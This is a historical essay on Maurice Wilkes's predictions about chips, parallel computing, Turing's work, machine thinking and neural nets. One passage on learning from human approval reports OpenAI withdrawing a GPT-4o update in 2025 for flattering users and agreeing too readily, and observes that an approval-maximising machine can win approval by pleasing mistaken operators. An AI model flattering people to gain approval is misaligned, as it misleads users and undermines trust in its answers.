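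The third forecast concerned portable software. Programming languages were beginning to move from one make of computer to another, and Wilkes hoped that operating systems would follow. For about twenty years the big commercial ones did not. Manufacturers did not want their systems to run on competitors' hardware, and Wilkes thought there was also a technical obstacle. Nobody had made application programmers keep to a clear boundary between their software and the operating system, so changing the operating system would break existing programs. UNIX, which began as a small research system, escaped both problems. It was written in the portable language C, and it was ready when the makers of new workstations needed an operating system in the 1980s. Its descendants and imitators now run on most phones and all of the largest supercomputers, so the hope of 1967 was fulfilled on a larger scale than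 he can have had in mind.

### The limits of CMOS

Wilkes's most detailed late forecast was about chips. In the CMOS paper, from about 1995, he compared the IBM 704 of 1954, which took 36 microseconds to add two numbers, with machines of the time that took a few nanoseconds, a speed-up of roughly 10,000 times. A calculation that once took ten minutes could by then run 15 times a second.

Most of the recent gain came from making transistors smaller. A logic circuit switches by charging the small capacitance of the wires and transistor inputs connected to it. When everything shrinks, the available current falls, but the capacitance falls faster, so the circuit switches sooner. Wilkes thought this would stop when a stored 1 consisted of hundreds of electrons instead of thousands. A count of *N* electrons varies randomly by about √*N*, which is 1 per cent when *N* is 10,000 but 10 per cent when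 *N* is 100. At that level, a circuit can no longer reliably distinguish a 1 from a 0.

Wilkes put the limit at a feature size of 0.1 or perhaps 0.05 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Chips then had features of 0.35 micron, and the industry planned to reach 0.1 in 2007. Beyond the limit, he wrote, smaller circuits might be useful for memory but would be no faster, and there would "certainly be no more routine doubling of speed every two years".

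In *Moore's Law and the Future*, a lecture from 2002 or later, Wilkes put more weight on another physical limit, the thickness of the insulating layer inside each transistor. That layer was down to 1.3 nanometres, less than five atoms, and electrons tunnel through a layer much thinner than that. He expected progress to continue until 2005, with "a distinct chance" of failure after that.

The predicted date was very accurate. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, and the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at a little over 6 gigahertz. If clock rates had doubled every two years, they would have reached about 3,900 gigahertz. The routine doubling had ended, though processors continued to improve by doing more work in each cycle.

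Wilkes was wrong about how small transistors could get. Intel was selling chips from a 0.09-micron process in 2004 and a 0.045-micron process in 2007, and transistors went on shrinking long after that. These labels are loose, but the transistors had passed his limits. For the 2007 chips, Intel replaced the usual insulator with a hafnium compound, which could be thicker and so let fewer electrons through. Wilkes was right about the consequence for users but only partly right about the physics. Clock rates stopped rising mainly because of heat. Tunnelling contributed to this, since a transistor that leaks current wastes power even when it is idle, but a shortage of electrons did not.

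He also worried about how manufacturers would print such small features. In *CMOS Workstations and Servers* (1998), Wilkes reported the view of Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres might print features as small as 0.13 micron. Below that, Moore thought the best hope was extreme ultraviolet, focused by mirrors more accurate than the Hubble telescope's. Wilkes gave its wavelength as about 130 nanometres, about ten times the true figure. Moore was right about extreme ultraviolet, but manufacturers only began using it in volume around 2019. Until then they used 193-nanometre light, putting water between the lens and the chip and printing fine patterns in several passes.

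Wilkes was also concerned about memory, as he had been when he designed EDSAC. In *The Memory Gap and the Future of High Performance Memories*, Wilkes (2001) recalled that mercury delay lines had held up early processors. Semiconductor memory had nearly closed the gap between processor and memory speeds in the 1970s, but the gap was widening again. By his figures, processors were getting 60 per cent faster each year and main memory only 10 per cent, which would multiply the gap by more than 40 in a decade. He thought that computers would eventually have to use the faster and bulkier kind of memory chip throughout. Instead, processor speeds levelled off, and designers added more and larger caches, the remedy he had helped to introduce in 1965.

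### Parallel machines and pattern recognition

If single processors stopped getting faster, the obvious alternative was to use many at once. Wilkes had said in 1967 that any revolutionary advance would have to come this way. He added that this would work only if designers kept most of the hardware busy, so he expected that highly parallel machines would have to specialise in particular kinds of problem.

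By the 1990s Wilkes was sceptical of conference speakers' promises that compilers would take an ordinary program and spread it over many processors, which he called "a pipe dream". His main argument was that a compiler cannot, in general, divide the work evenly, because it would have to know in advance how long each piece will run. If it divides eight minutes of work into three pieces of one minute and one of five, the program still takes five minutes on four processors. It runs only 1.6 times faster, and three of the processors are idle for four of those minutes. He also argued that a good parallel program often needs a different algorithm, and that the algorithm is already fixed by the time someone has written the program in C.

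Wilkes made an exception for jobs made up of many independent tasks, such as running one simulation from many starting points or answering requests from many users on a server. Parallelism lets a server handle more requests, though no single user gets an answer sooner. He later recalled that people had accused him of "being negative".

Wilkes was right about compilers. Chipmakers turned to processors with several cores from about 2005, and programmers still have to do much of the work needed to use them. But he badly underestimated how many jobs would suit parallel hardware. In 1995 he predicted that people would hear little more of machines in which one instruction operates on many pieces of data at once. Graphics processors work on very nearly this principle, and they became the standard hardware for training neural networks. He also repeated a remark that there was little prospect of a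 strong market for computers that cost millions of dollars and were hard to program, but AI companies now buy enough of them to fill whole buildings.

In his lecture on Moore's law, Wilkes said that special-purpose hardware had usually failed because general-purpose computers overtook it before it was finished. Once their progress slowed, he said, it would be worth building special coprocessors to work under the control of an ordinary computer. A graphics processor in an AI server fits that description well.

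In his 1967 lecture, Wilkes had named the field where parallelism might matter most. He said computers were "woefully inefficient" at recognising two-dimensional patterns, and he did not exclude a conceptual breakthrough there that would revolutionise all of computing. The 1996 sequel does not mention the subject. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics processors. Neural networks then transformed the processing of language and program code too, and Wilkes had regarded syntax analysis as partly pattern recognition. He had offered the breakthrough only as a possibility, and apparently lost interest in it, but it looks better today than anything else in the lecture.

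### Did computers need Turing's 1936 paper?

Wilkes thought that Alan Turing's 1936 result on universal machines had nothing to do with building computers. Turing's paper describes an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He proved that one such machine could be universal, meaning that it could do the work of any other if its tape held a coded description of that machine. Many computer science courses start from this result.

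He said so at a dinner in Turing's honour at King's College, Cambridge, on 1 October 1997. The University of Cambridge's *The Relics Project* quotes the speech, in which he called the paper a distinguished contribution to mathematics. He then asked whether one had to explain the Turing machine before designing an electronic computer, and answered, "There is no connection at all." In 2009 he told Anderson that nothing in the paper had "any practical significance" and compared the fuss about it to the doctrine of the Trinity. He added that an engineer who heard of the stored-program idea would see at once that it was the way to do it, and "that was all there was to know".

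This is hard to fault as an account of EDSAC. Wilkes learned the idea from the EDVAC report and the Moore School, and his difficulties were with mercury, valves and timing, which Turing's paper does not help with. He also told his Kyoto audience that Eckert and Mauchly had made considerable progress on the new design before von Neumann joined them.

Historians who credit Turing, such as Jack Copeland and Martin Davis, reply that the idea could have reached Wilkes indirectly. The physicist Stanley Frankel recalled in 1972 that von Neumann had urged him to study Turing's paper in about 1943 or 1944, and had insisted that the fundamental conception was Turing's. If so, von Neumann already had the universal machine in mind when he wrote the report that Wilkes sat up reading in 1946. Turing also designed a computer, the ACE, and told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that such machines were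 practical versions of his universal machine.

Davis also argues that universality was not obvious to engineers. As late as 1956 Howard Aiken, who had built large calculators at Harvard, said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for differential equations and a machine for department-store bills needed the same basic logic. Turing had shown twenty years earlier why it was no coincidence. Wilkes partly answered this argument when he told Hally that Aiken was a great pioneer who had turned reactionary, and that the people building the early computers did not listen to him. The catering firm J. Lyons copied most of EDSAC's circuits for its own computer, LEO, and used it for payrolls, apparently without needing a theorem to be confident that it would work.

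The case that Turing decisively influenced the stored-program design is weak, because Frankel was writing almost thirty years after the event and the EDVAC report does not cite Turing. But "no connection at all" is too strong. The ACE is a direct connection, and Turing's proof explains why one design could serve both the astronomers and the payroll clerks, as Wilkes had found by building it.

### What the pioneers did not foresee

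Anderson also asked Wilkes what had surprised him most about computers since 1949, and he said it was the speed. He and his contemporaries had seen that computers would be important in business as well as science, but they "could have no idea of timescale", partly because they were young and partly because they could not foresee semiconductors. Semiconductors had made computers small, cheap and powerful, but for Wilkes, who had kept 3,000 valves running, the most important improvement was in reliability: "We used to pray for reliability," he said, and "our prayer was answered".

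## Can machines think? Wilkes's answers from 1951 onwards

By 1951 British newspapers were calling computers "electronic brains", and Wilkes had noticed how much people wanted to believe it. Some were disappointed when he explained how a machine worked. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett suggested to him that this eagerness was like the public's interest in performing animals.

Wilkes (1951) addressed the question in *Can Machines Think?*, published in the weekly magazine the *Spectator* on 10 August 1951. He set aside the word "think" as too vague and instead used a question that Alan Turing had proposed the year before, which was whether a machine could succeed in the imitation game. In this game, an examiner exchanges typed messages with a machine in another room, and the machine tries to pass as a human being. Wilkes wrote that no existing machine was "in the least capable" of this, and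 asked whether that would always be so.

### From universal machines to learning

His first premise was that computers are universal machines, able to replace any specially built one. They need only a small, logically complete set of basic operations, such as adding and subtracting, and all the complexity is in the program. Wilkes did not think it mattered that the first computers were designed with arithmetic in mind. The premise leaves open whether a machine can think, but if one can, a large enough computer with the right program could do the same work, so nobody has to invent a special thinking machine.

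Wilkes's second premise was that programs can alter themselves, as EDSAC's already did in loops and subroutines. His example was converting pence into pounds, shillings and pence, when a pound was 240 pence and a shilling 12. Given 1,000 pence, the program subtracts 240 as many times as it can, which is four, and prints 4. It then changes the 240 in its own instructions to 12 and runs the same loop on the remaining 40 pence, which gives 3 shillings and leaves 4 pence. If a program can change one instruction, he argued, it can change others, until little of the original is left. The changes can also depend on data from outside.

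A program can at least appear to learn. Wilkes imagined a machine that deciphers Morse code by comparing each incoming character with a stored list until it finds a match. The search is fastest when the most common letters are at the top, so the program counts the letters it receives and reorders the list accordingly.

He gave no figures, but an alphabet of four letters is enough to show the effect. Suppose that E, T, M and Q make up 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent of a message. With the list in that order, the average number of comparisons per letter is

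1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.85.

The figure is 3.15 when the list is in the opposite order. A machine that starts with that order soon reduces the figure to 1.85. If it is then given text in a language where Q is the most common letter and E the rarest, the figure returns to 3.15, then falls again once the new counts outweigh the old ones.

Wilkes also described a case that would defeat the program, a message whose sentences alternate between two languages. In the four-letter example, the combined counts settle at 30 per cent each for E and Q and 20 per cent each for T and M. The best single order then needs 2.3 comparisons per letter, and the machine never does better, however long it runs. Because the machine learns only in the way that someone has planned, the programmer would have had to foresee this case, but could then easily have provided for it, for instance by keeping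 a separate count for each language.

Wilkes thought the same principles might let a machine learn noughts and crosses by trial and error, and perhaps even draughts. He did not count it as learning if a program already contained all the rules for winning. Visitors to that summer's Festival of Britain could play Nim against a Ferranti machine with such a program. In the version that Jones describes, players take one, two or three counters in turn from a total of 13, and whoever takes the last one wins. The first player can always win by taking one counter and then leaving a multiple of four each time, so a machine that follows this rule can play perfectly without learning anything. Draughts proved easier than Wilkes supposed, as Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that improved with experience by 1955.

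### A dispute on the BBC

The Morse program raises an old objection to thinking machines. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's analytical engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform, but could not originate anything. In May 1951, three speakers in a BBC radio series each judged her remark differently.

Douglas Hartree accepted the remark. He said that even when a program modifies itself, the machine carries out "literally and blindly" what the programmer has thought out. Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project, had reservations, because quite a short program can lead to calculations too complex for its own author to predict. Turing rejected the remark as people usually understood it. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but said we need not know the consequences of our orders. If a program did something interesting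 that nobody had anticipated, he would say that the machine had originated it.

Wilkes gave the last talk in the series, on 5 June, and spoke mainly about EDSAC's scientific work. He also mentioned that some programming work seems to need human intelligence but actually follows a set of rules, and pointed out that nobody had yet programmed a machine to play bridge. His article two months later puts him somewhere between Hartree and Turing. The Morse program succeeds only in cases its programmer anticipated, as Hartree would have expected, but Wilkes did not conclude that every program must have this limitation.

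Turing had the better argument. Newman had said that a computer obeys its instructions only as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if set the other. The comparison shows that the machine has no choice, but people may still not know in advance what it will do. Engineers who train a language model today write the training procedure themselves, yet they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

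### Teaching by approval

Wilkes then turned to a "much more speculative" possibility, a general learning program that would let a patient operator teach a machine any subject. The operator would type in a question or a piece of information, and the machine would print symbols in reply. The operator's next message would include approval or disapproval. The machine would keep modifying its program to get as many approving messages as possible.

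He considered this "altogether of a different order of difficulty" from the Morse program. He knew of no detailed proposal for doing it, so whether anyone would succeed was a matter of opinion. Turing's 1950 article had already suggested educating a "child machine" with rewards and punishments, though only in outline. Turing told BBC listeners that the method should be closely related to teaching, whereas Wilkes thought it might not much resemble the way people teach each other. Wilkes also said that great progress would require much bigger and perhaps faster machines, though they would not need to be more complex than existing ones.

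Anthony Oettinger, a young visitor from Harvard, soon wrote two small learning programs for EDSAC and published an account of them in 1952. One simulated a child sent out shopping. It picked at random from eight imaginary shops until it found the article it had been sent for, and remembered some of what it had seen on the way, so it could go straight to the right shop next time. The other learned from the operator's approval or disapproval which response to give to a signal. This second program was a small version of Wilkes's scheme, but it could learn only the kind of thing Oettinger had designed it to learn.

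Wilkes returned to the subject in October 1953 with a five-page paper in the *Proceedings of the IRE*, an American engineering journal, again called "Can Machines Think?". He may have used the title twice more, since the index to Beebe (2026), *A Bibliography of Publications of Sir Maurice V. Wilkes*, lists another item from 1953 and one from 1957 under both "can" and "machines". At the Turing dinner in 1997, Wilkes cited an article he had written in response to Turing and called himself the first "professional" in artificial intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, the speech was humorous, and Turing obviously has a better claim.

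Developers now train language models with something close to Wilkes's scheme. In the version OpenAI described in 2022, people rank several answers to the same question, a second neural network learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the language model so that the second network scores its answers higher. This training changes billions of numerical parameters rather than the model's instructions, but human approval guides the changes, as in Wilkes's scheme.

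The main difference is that the model has already learned most of what it knows by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Learning from approval alone would be far too slow. An operator who judged one answer every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would make about a million judgements. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion words and fragments of words. Wilkes let his operator type in information too, but the program's only goal was approval, and no operator would have had the patience to teach it much.

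Another difficulty is that people sometimes approve of the wrong things. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A machine designed to seek "the maximum possible number" of approving messages, as Wilkes put it, can get more of them by pleasing its operator, even when the operator is mistaken.

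Wilkes did not discuss whether thinking machines might be dangerous or hard to control in the *Spectator* article, the 1967 Turing lecture or his 2002 paper on neural nets. His 1964 essay "A World Dominated by Computers?" has a more ominous title, but the part he recalled in 1996 was about computer networks and telephone calls. Turing had raised the question in his BBC talk, where he imagined people keeping machines subservient by switching off the power. Wilkes may have thought the danger remote or outside his subject, or may not have had room for it.

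### Passing the imitation game

Machines can now pass as human in typed conversation, which no machine could do in 1951. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants hold two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. After five minutes, participants had to say which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a particular human character. They picked Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

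Turing had told BBC listeners that this would probably happen by the end of the century, so his prediction was about 25 years too early. Wilkes gave no date. The result answers Wilkes's question as he worded it, but GPT-4.5 was judged human only 36 per cent of the time without the instructions about character. The examiners were also students and paid volunteers with little time, and an expert with a whole afternoon would be harder to fool.

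Wilkes's article left out most metaphysical and theological arguments about whether a machine that passes the test really thinks. He addressed only the claim that a machine could not think because it could never know that it was thinking. He warned that arguments of this kind lead "all too rapidly to solipsism", the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. We have no direct access to other people's consciousness and judge them by what they say and do, so anyone who rejects such evidence from a machine needs a reason to accept it from other people.

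The neighbour has a brain like one's own and a similar history, which is a fairly good reason to think the neighbour is conscious. A language model has neither, and it learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote. One can therefore doubt that a model is conscious without doubting that other people are. These differences don't prove that it isn't, however, and Wilkes's warning still applies to anyone who claims to know that a machine has no consciousness merely because nobody can observe it.

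### Flapping wings and analogue brains

By 1967 researchers in artificial intelligence were starting to build computer-controlled machines that could handle objects. In his Turing lecture, Wilkes doubted that their approach was the right one for automatic assembly in factories. He said that animals and machines are made of different materials and work on different principles, and that engineers who copied animals had usually gone wrong, as with early flying machines that had flapping wings. He expected assembly machines to look more like machine tools than fingers and thumbs, and to rely heavily on sensors. Most industrial robots since then have roughly fitted this description.

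He was talking about assembly, but his argument also applies to thought. If an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings, a machine may be able to think without working like a brain. His next major statement on the subject is therefore rather surprising.

In August 1992, aged 79, Wilkes published "Artificial Intelligence as the Year 2000 Approaches" in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. Gordon Novak, an AI researcher at the University of Texas, summarised his argument in *Letter in response to M. V. Wilkes* (1992) as the claim that digital computers cannot simulate the operation of the analogue brain. Novak called the argument "old, tired, and very wrong", so Wilkes may have put it more carefully than this summary does.

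Novak replied that the brain is partly digital, because neurons fire in separate spikes. Novak also argued that the brain cannot depend on very accurate analogue quantities. Body temperature and blood nutrients vary during the day, and both affect neurons. People also get tired, drink alcohol and lose neurons as they age, yet they remain intelligent. Novak reckoned that the brain's components are seldom stable to two digits, whereas a computer carries six digits even in its less accurate mode of arithmetic.

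On these figures, the computer's rounding errors are about 10,000 times smaller than the brain's own fluctuations. A defender of Wilkes could answer that small errors grow. If an error doubled at every step, one part in a million would exceed one part in a hundred after 14 steps, and the simulation would soon differ from the brain it was copying. But a cup of coffee would also change what that brain did next, without stopping it from thinking. The simulation only has to behave as some working brain might, even if it doesn't match one particular brain exactly.

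Modern AI supports Novak on precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for training its V3 model, released in 2024, with 8-bit numbers. The main format it used can introduce a rounding error of about 6 per cent, which is worse than Novak's estimate for the brain. Such models can do a great deal of what people call intelligent without simulating a brain, as the argument about flapping wings would suggest, but this does not show that anyone could build a brain simulation.

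Wilkes also seems to have argued from computers' track record. Gams, in *Weak Intelligence*, credits him and the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle with an "empirical argument" that computers improve so quickly that if they had been even slightly intelligent ten years ago, their intelligence would be obvious to everyone by now. Such doubts were common at the time. Gams (1995), in *Strong vs. Weak AI*, described a "New AI Winter" after disappointing results from Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American CYC project, a huge database of common-sense facts. Critics said that computers had changed little in thirty years except in speed and storage, and so were unlikely to become intelligent.

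The empirical argument was reasonable evidence against the methods of the day but weak evidence against digital computers, because nobody knew how much speed and storage intelligence would need. In 1951 Wilkes himself had expected great progress to become possible with machines that differed from EDSAC only in size. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model would fill EDSAC's enlarged memory about 360 million times.

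Herbert Grosch, an American computing pioneer, joined the argument in May 1993. Beebe's index lists his letter under "defense" and "Maurice", so he presumably defended Wilkes. Later results from AI systems running on digital hardware counted against Wilkes's view. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

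### Neural nets

Wilkes had watched the method behind these systems for more than thirty years. In *A Personal Revisitation of Neural Nets*, Wilkes (2002) recalled seeing some of the earliest practical work at MIT in the late 1960s. The networks of that time used simple perceptrons, units that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and switch on if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that these perceptrons could not compute certain functions. The best known is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

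To prove that a single unit cannot solve the problem, let its weights be *a* and *b* and its threshold *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off. A network with a layer of units between input and output can solve the problem. Wilkes dated the revival of interest to around 1980, when new algorithms made it possible to train such networks and computers had become much more powerful.

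In January 1990 Wilkes heard European experts present neural nets for speech in Nuremberg, and decided that the nets could not match conventional methods and that he could forget about them for the time being. In 2002 he still thought he had been right. He also thought that neural nets got more credit than they deserved because of the romance of artificial intelligence, and opened his paper with a comic verse to that effect.

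Wilkes described training soberly and accurately. The computer repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on examples that people have already classified, much as a statistician fits a curve to data. He then looked for a proven application and found one in the US Postal Service, whose machines read addresses and printed bar codes on envelopes. One of the system's three modules for reading handwritten digits used a neural net from Bell Laboratories. Other software located the address and interpreted it as a whole. Wilkes concluded that neural nets had won "a small but honourable niche".

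He said it was impossible to assess how far neural nets would go, but that progress was "not likely to be rapid" and there were no signs that they would come to dominate the recognition of characters and scenes. Both predictions looked wrong within about ten years. The Bell Laboratories network, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989, was an early convolutional network, a type that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. A much larger network of the same type won the image-recognition contest of 2012. This was the breakthrough in pattern recognition that Wilkes had hoped for in 1967, though he had not recognised it when he examined an early version.

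Wilkes knew of the main factors behind the later success of neural nets. Around 1995 he observed that faster processors were making algorithms "once of academic interest only" useful in industry, and he singled out pattern recognition. In the 2002 paper he noted that neural nets were "very hungry for computation". He also reported a common view that they were always the second-best solution, because a method with more human knowledge built in would surely do better. But he saw that engineers could retrain a neural net on new examples when the mail changed, while people had to rethink a system of rules. As computing became cheap and examples plentiful, that advantage mattered more than the knowledge people could build in by hand.
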